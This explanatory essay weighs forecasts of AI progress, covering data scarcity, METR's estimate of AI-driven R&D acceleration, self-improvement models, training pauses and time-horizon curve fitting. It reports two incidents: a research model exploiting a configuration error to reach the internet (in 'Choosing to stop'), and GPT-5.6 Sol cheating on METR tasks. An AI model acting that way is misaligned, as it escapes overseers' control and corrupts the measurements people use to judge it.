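Larger models need more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best use of extra training compute is to increase model size and training text in about equal proportion, so the text needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows by 3.75 times a year, text has to nearly double each year and grow about 27-fold in five years. People don't write new text that fast, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

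Developers could train models on images, sound and video, or on text that models write. Simply training each model on the previous one's output works badly. In some experiments, performance levelled off and then got worse. A more promising method is to have a model use a lot of computing power to improve its answer, by trying and checking alternatives, and then train the next model to give the improved answer straight away. AlphaGo Zero did this when it trained its network on the results of its search.

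Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of human-written text may slow progress but need not stop it, because computing power can replace much of the missing data. Their argument is most convincing for subjects where answers are easy to check automatically, such as mathematics and programming, so a shortage could slow progress in some subjects but not others.

### Research gets harder

Moore's law, the best-known steady trend in technology, is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Genewein and colleagues report a 2020 estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that maintaining this pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The number of researchers had to grow by roughly 7% a year to keep the trend going. Anyone who extrapolated the trend correctly was relying on that growth, even if they didn't know it.

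AI research probably gets harder in the same way, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Genewein and colleagues reply that a laboratory could multiply artificial researchers far faster than a country can train human ones. Starting 20 times as many copies of a program takes hours if the chips are available and weeks if someone has to install them. Genewein and colleagues also calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase takes little more than a year.

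That last figure is somewhat generous, as they acknowledge, because part of the tenfold growth comes from spending more. At constant cost, the factor is 4.5 and the increase takes nearly two years. This is still very fast compared with the roughly four decades in Bloom's estimate. The bigger difficulty is that extra copies can supply only the thinking. Somebody still has to run the experiments, and chips that run artificial researchers aren't available to train new models.

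### Would human researchers stop at human level?

Progress might slow near human level in particular because human-level minds do the research. Designers of any intelligence might find it increasingly hard to improve their machines as the machines approached their own level.

The objection that people can't build a machine more skilled than themselves has little support for single tasks. The programmers who built the best chess engines couldn't have beaten a grandmaster. They only needed to tell which of two versions won more games. The objection is stronger when people have to supply the answers or judge the work.

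The argument that progress will stall near human level is stronger when the task is AI research itself. But the difficulty there is that improvements get harder to find, which has no obvious connection with human level. If human researchers can't keep up with that difficulty, algorithms will improve more slowly, and this could happen well below human level or far above it. A machine that matched its designers at research would add many new researchers, so progress might speed up at human level.

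AI systems can be useful to researchers before they match them. They already write code and help plan and analyse experiments. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider AI speeding up AI research to be the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and note that the laboratories are best placed to measure it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

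The most detailed outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so the pace without it would have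 been about 1.2 times the old one.

The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The index also covers mostly tasks with clear answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought progress might have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

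Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would also help other developers go faster.

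Anthropic's own estimates were a little lower. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, and later at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Some outsiders had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

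Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, saying that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because individual productivity isn't the same as the speed of a company. Suppose staff work takes half the time needed to develop a model, and waiting for training takes the other half. If the staff work goes 12 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of what it was, and development is only 1.85 times as fast.

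People still direct the work. Staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI would soon do more on its own. METR found no major shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would block progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

### Could AI research sustain its own acceleration?

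An intelligence explosion requires more than a doubling of the pace. Each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to make the next one come sooner, even though improvements keep getting harder. Tadepalli asks whether this could happen with a fixed number of chips and human researchers in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

Many earlier models treat research as a single quantity, so that enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading figures. He separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much research a given number of chips produces on those tasks.

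Gains in AI capability and efficiency depend on each other. If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. Under the paper's estimate of how poorly one task substitutes for another, an AI that can do half the tasks could raise output at most about sixfold, however many copies ran. This weakens the reply that laboratories can simply run more AI researchers. If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so less of each gets done.

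Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for two kinds of progress, which are improving efficiency and raising the limit that human tasks set on research. Each rate is the number of times that efficiency or the limit doubles when total research effort doubles. Acceleration sustains itself only if both rates are above 1.

| Kind of progress | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
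| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The lower return determines the long-run pace. With a return of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.07, an increase of about 5%. With a return of 0.45, it would cut the growth rate by about a third. Tadepalli ran simulations that drew each uncertain quantity from its plausible range, and the acceleration sustained itself in 49% of them.

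The 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows, which published estimates put at rates that differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The model also leaves out the chips needed to train new systems and run experiments, the limits that Whitfill and colleagues emphasise. Including them would probably lower the 49%. But even if progress didn't accelerate with fixed hardware, the trend wouldn't end, because companies are still buying more hardware. Machines could pass human experts at an ordinary pace, without an explosion.

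### Choosing to stop

People can also slow a trend on purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut off internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out.

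In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay was still in force in early December. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't good enough by January.

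A single delay shifts the trend line to the right without changing its slope. If Anthropic's delay lasts six weeks, the crossing point moves by at most six weeks, and probably by less, because the company is continuing smaller experiments. A second measure could reduce the slope. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. If new models came every 13 weeks and the wait added two full weeks each time, progress would run at 13/15, or about 87%, of its former pace. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the rule wholly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add a total of 84 days.

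Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because the company alone knew the original date and decides when the safety work is finished. The article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its investor filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also points out that new products kept arriving on schedule. A chart of released models might therefore not show the delay for months.

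Competition makes longer pauses difficult. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he wants a law that would make all of them wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Genewein and colleagues think that rivalry between companies and countries may override the pressure to slow down, but that a serious accident could change this.

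On the day of Amodei's second essay, according to UA.News, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Under such a limit, machines could pass the best humans and then stop improving at a point people had chosen.

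## Fitting the curve and projecting it forward

A forecaster who expects the inputs to keep growing still has to choose what type of curve to fit to past scores. An S-curve that is about to flatten and an exponential that will continue for another decade can pass through the same points.

### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

The logistic function, the standard S-curve, has the formula

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))).

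L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and m is the turning point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. The curve rises fastest at m and more slowly each year after that.

Take two curves with k = 1. The first has a ceiling of 100 and a turning point at t = 10. The second has a ceiling of 1,000 and a turning point at t = 12.3.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
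| 8 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 |
| 12 | 88 | 426 |
| 14 | 98 | 845 |

At t = 5 the curves are practically identical, although one is heading ten times higher than the other. Long before the turning point, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the exponential term, so the formula is very nearly

y ≈ L exp(−km) × exp(kt).

Well before its turning point, a logistic curve with ceiling L, growth rate k and turning point m is approximately an exponential, L exp(−km) exp(kt). You can therefore estimate k and the product L exp(−km) from early data, but not L itself. If you multiply the ceiling by ten and delay the turning point by ln 10 / k, which is 2.3 time units when k = 1, the product stays the same and the early part of the curve barely changes.

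The first sign of a ceiling is a fall in percentage growth. The growth rate of a logistic curve is k(1 − y/L), so it has dropped by a tenth when the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and by half at the turning point. But real scores are noisy, and if each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, a forecaster might not be able to tell 50 from 91 at t = 10, when the first curve is already halfway to its ceiling.

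### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores on leading tests often approach the maximum within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note, and two years is too short to show a long trend. METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum because it measures ability by task length.

METR first asks professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length. Each AI model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

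p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. (This curve describes one model at one moment. It has nothing to do with whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model then completes 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its time horizon is 12 hours if it has to succeed 50% of the time, but only h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1.2 hours, if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

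METR then plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date. A straight line on this chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The values below come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, which it updates as it tests new models, and from its related reports.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
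| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (reported) | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

The first two values come from METR's original set of tasks and the others from a larger set that it introduced in January 2026. The values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

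Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but it has grown faster since 2024. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days with the original tasks and 89 days with the larger set. Later estimates are closer to four months.

The projected date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which is log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Starting from February 2026, the horizon would reach a month in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months, in May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days.

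The chart uses human completion times to measure the length of tasks but has no line for human performance, so none of those dates marks a point where AI overtakes people. An AI system with a horizon of a month would complete half of the test tasks that take a skilled professional a month, but its work might be better or worse than the professional's. METR says that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. If METR had timed them instead, every task time and every horizon would have been shorter.

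### What the measurements can and can't settle

Forecasts now depend heavily on METR's choices, as the result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The model cheated in some attempts. If METR counts those attempts as failures, the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours, and if it accepts them, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider either figure robust. The two differ by about 4.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the scoring choice shifts the forecast by about a year and a half.

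METR also has few long tasks. The larger set has about 230 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR therefore considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that even the larger set was nearly saturated.

When few tasks are near a model's limit, the shape of the fitted curve strongly affects the estimated horizon. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only make the model look more capable. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope gentler, which pushes the 50% point further out. Leaving out the publicly available tasks also lowered the horizon, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that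 drop came from a handful of research tasks that the model did unusually well.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. It has therefore probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the models that can do them. METR's rough correction reduces the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

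These problems affect the slope less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain times. A consistent error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons equally shifts the line without changing its slope. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any milestone by only about five months.

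An error that grows with task length would change the line's slope. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no human completion times, so it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

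This weakens the idea that the line measures progress at a constant rate, but it doesn't support the view that progress will slow down. Models crossed the easy stretch mostly in 2023 and 2024. They crossed the harder stretch, from half an hour to five hours, in about a year, so the correction makes their recent progress look faster relative to their earlier progress.

### Different tasks, different horizons

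A single line can't describe METR's own figures for all kinds of work. Time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are poor at interpreting images.

METR's tasks also need automatic scoring, and developers can train their models on anything that can be scored automatically. METR has begun to address this. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when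 METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's internal data provide another check. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

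We can convert these into rough time horizons with METR's formula. If a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the first group and 5.7 hours in the second, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, not much slower than METR's trend. However, the October horizon was far below the 12 hours that METR had measured for a model released in February. Two points are too few for a precise fit, and the companies' models differ, but rounding is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

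In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from such data. He argues that real work is much messier than test tasks, that the charts greatly overstate how long a research task AI can do, and that the gap is widening. He relies on horizons at 80% success, which he says grew far more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Horizons at 50% success look better. Both trends could be real if agents are learning to do harder tasks some of the time without becoming reliable at easier ones.

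Task length alone also predicts success rather poorly. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A trend for a particular job, if one exists, would better predict when AI will take over that job.

### The S-curve that was supposed to have turned

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data fitted a plateau at least as well as an exponential. METR had considered an S-curve and found a turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the last released in November 2025, and found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

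Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 on the measured horizons, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't decisive, because METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons rather than the horizons themselves.

The choice of scale largely determines which models influence the fit. If a curve misses a horizon of 160 minutes by 10%, the squared error is 16² = 256. If it gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of 2, a tenfold mistake, the squared error is only (0.3)² = 0.09. When the curve is fitted to raw minutes, the last few models therefore determine most of its shape and the rest have almost no effect. Fitting the logarithms gives equal percentage mistakes equal weight, so the early models have much more influence. Neither choice is wrong, but an exponential is at a disadvantage on the scale that Ge and colleagues used.

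A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the turning point. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about an hour and a half, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of about 1 hour 50 minutes. The fitted curve must therefore have been somewhere near 100 minutes at its turning point in early June, which implies a plateau of a little over three hours.

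Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in their data. METR estimated its horizon on the same original tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes. That is well above the plateau, although the 95% interval, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, includes the plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

Part of that last rise came from METR's change of tasks. GPT-5's measured horizon went from 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours when METR switched to the larger set. Raising the plateau by the same proportion puts it at a little over five hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is still more than twice that, and even the 7 hours 11 minutes METR found without the public tasks is above the plateau. So the single S-curve almost certainly levelled off too early.

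Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts. One is the basic ability of a language model and the other is the gain from training it to reason through a problem before answering. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the model multiplies them together:

horizon = c × base × (1 + d × reasoning).

In the fit, the base part had its turning point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026. The combined projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

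This second forecast is harder to judge because it predicted a plateau starting just when METR could no longer measure the leading models. But by then it had already fallen behind the measured results. METR's seven-month trend, starting from about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original tasks, reaches only about four hours by July 2026. A projection close to that trend would have been far too low for Claude Opus 4.6, even allowing for the change of tasks.

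Ge and colleagues wrote that they only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They also called continued exponential growth plausible. Their failed turning point supports the claim about fragility in a way, because their curve was another that fitted the data closely and then went wrong within months.

The idea of multiplying S-curves is more valuable than the dates. Ge and colleagues prove that a series of technologies that each level off can together produce nearly exponential growth until the last one flattens. On this view, the trend continues only if developers keep finding new sources of improvement as large as reasoning. It also means that one method running out isn't enough evidence to predict a plateau. Someone who noticed in late 2024 that larger models were bringing smaller gains could have been right, yet still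 have wrongly predicted that overall progress would stall.

People who expect progress to accelerate face a similar problem. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and the first doubling takes four months. Each later doubling might take the same time as the one before, 10% less, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 10.8 months | 26 months |
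| The same time | 12 months | 40 months |
| 10% more than the last | 13.2 months | 64 months |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest curves are only 2.4 months apart, too small a gap for current measurements to detect reliably. Ten doublings would bring the horizon to about six years of full-time work, which the slowest curve reaches more than three years after the fastest. If every doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon would mean only that tasks no longer got harder for AI as they got longer. METR mentions a forecast by the AI Futures Project in which the assumption about how doubling times change can alone move the arrival of an automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

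### How errors grow with distance

Forecasts of other technologies give some idea of how quickly extrapolations go wrong. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), the economists J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond extrapolated the costs of 53 technologies, including computer chips and solar panels, using only the data available at each of various past dates. They then compared these forecasts with the actual costs.

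Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a straight line with random shocks that don't cancel out. If the forecaster has m years of data and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is roughly

K² (τ + τ²/m),

where K reflects how erratic the technology is. The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from having measured the slope imperfectly, so that the projected line drifts further from the true one every year. The second term becomes the larger of the two once the forecaster looks further ahead than the data go back.

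Suppose there are ten years of data and the typical error one year ahead is a factor of 1.2.

| Years ahead | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | factor of 2.2 |
| 20 | factor of 3.8 |

The formula matched the errors in the historical forecasts well. This is encouraging for trend extrapolation, because simple methods worked about as well as the formula predicted across very different technologies. But Farmer and Lafond had left out technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, so the results apply only where there was a real trend to extrapolate. Their model also assumes that the underlying slope stays the same, so it accounts for bad luck and poor measurement but not for a ceiling or a new method.

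METR's trend has changed slope at least once, around 2024. METR also found faster progress at Anthropic after October 2025, on a different measure. Because the record is so short and changeable, a ten-year projection depends mostly on the assumption that the slope won't change again.

### How long does a trend last?

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last when we know only how long it has lasted so far. If we come across it at a random point in its life, there is a 50% chance that we are in the first half, in which case it has longer to go than it has already lasted. More generally, the chance that it will last at least x times its present age is

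1 / (1 + x).

Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The formula gave a 50% chance that the wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, or a third to three times its age. It came down 20 years later.

METR's trend started in 2019 and was nearly eight years old by December 2026. Under Gott's rule, it has an even chance of lasting about eight more years and an 89% chance of lasting at least one more. The faster trend that started in 2024 is about three years old, so it has an even chance of lasting three more years and a 75% chance of lasting at least one more. The rule doesn't give us a way to choose which of the two trends to apply it to.

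Gott's rule also requires that we come across the trend at a random moment and know nothing else about it. But people publish charts when a line has been rising impressively, and sceptics examine it when it seems about to break. We also know quite a lot about the trend's causes. Spending on hardware has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and eight more years of that would multiply it by more than 1,500. Anyone who considers that impossible should expect the trend to slow sooner than the rule implies, unless better algorithms make up the difference. The rule is most useful as a check on people who are sure a trend will end next year or sure it will last for decades.

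### How forecasts of AI tests have done

Few forecasts of AI progress have been graded, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The graded forecasts often missed by a wide margin, and not always in the same direction.

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests by the end of June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on the other two tests, predicting 70.4% on recognising images altered to fool the system, where the result was 66.6%, and 88% on recognising actions in videos, where the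 result was 75.3%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI an average 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

We can also check METR's trend line against later results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the leading horizon to about three hours by February 2026, and doubling every four months would have brought it to about eight. METR measured 12 hours, so only the faster trend was within a factor-of-two margin of error. The straight-line projection for ForecastBench was also off by only a few months.

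Extrapolation has worked fairly well for about a year ahead on tasks where AI was already improving steadily. The worst miss, on MATH, came when the best score was so low that there was barely a trend to extrapolate. These are only a few cases, and much older chess forecasts were too optimistic, so it would be rash to conclude that forecasters usually underestimate AI.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

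Trend charts may leave out the most important future abilities. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the better way to predict how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do to some extent. But he thinks extrapolation fails badly for tasks AI can't do at all, and he expects most of the future economic value to come from those.

Erdil's main example is a 2016 table by Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, which had become some of the best-known uses of AI by 2025, so nobody could have extrapolated a score for programming from it. Erdil also mentions a 2012 exercise in which the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human level in the previous 20 years. Extrapolating their answers put human-level AI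 a century or more away.

Erdil would start instead from how hard a task is for any learning system. The human brain's resources are enough for the tasks people can do. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a person's learning up to age 30 takes about 10²⁴ operations. Developers already have that much computing power, so he concludes that they mainly lack good enough algorithms.

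Evolution found such algorithms, and Erdil estimates that its search used less than 10⁴⁵ operations. Developers had used at most about 10³⁰ by 2025. He assumes that the amount they need is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between those two numbers. If total computing power grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the fifteen factors of ten, so the chance of finding the right algorithms is

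3 / 15 = 20%.

He halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, then says the true probability should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

This method avoids assuming that future AI will be a better version of today's, but the 20% comes almost entirely from the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely. The probability would be much higher if the amount required were more likely to be near what developers have already used, and much lower if it were more likely to be near evolution's total. A forecaster who finds METR's line too fragile has little reason to trust this estimate more.

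Erdil's method is more useful for predicting the order in which AI will gain abilities. He expects AI to reach human level first where it has plenty of data and evolution hasn't given people very efficient methods. That puts scientific reasoning before tasks that depend on perception and movement, the opposite of what many economists assumed. The mathematical results of 2026 and METR's short horizons for visual tasks are consistent with his view.

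### Which height on the graph matters?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they object that the graph doesn't show what an AI system will be able to do when the line reaches a certain height, which is usually what we want to know.

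Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Researchers can predict fairly well how perplexity will fall as models grow. But nobody could have said in advance what perplexity a model would need to play chess at a given standard, so researchers had to build the model and test it.

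The objection is strongest against general measures, such as perplexity or an index that combines many tests, and much weaker when the graph shows the ability people care about. Chess forecasters, for example, knew a machine would need a rating of about 2800 to challenge the champion, and disagreed only about when one would reach it.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than perplexity because its units are lengths of human work. But a one-month horizon at 50% success doesn't mean that a company can hand over a month's work. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring horizons at 99% success would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors.

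Yudkowsky and Soares would accept short extrapolations of the measured quantity itself, but they say people have to run a system to learn what it can do. For longer-term questions, they make only a few predictions, which they consider easy because they don't depend on a date.

This is too strict for someone who has to plan, since a rough guess about next year's systems is better than none. But their objection gets stronger as the projection gets longer. None of METR's tasks involve talking to or working with other people, whereas most human projects that last for months do. For this reason, METR says, it would be unclear whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone.
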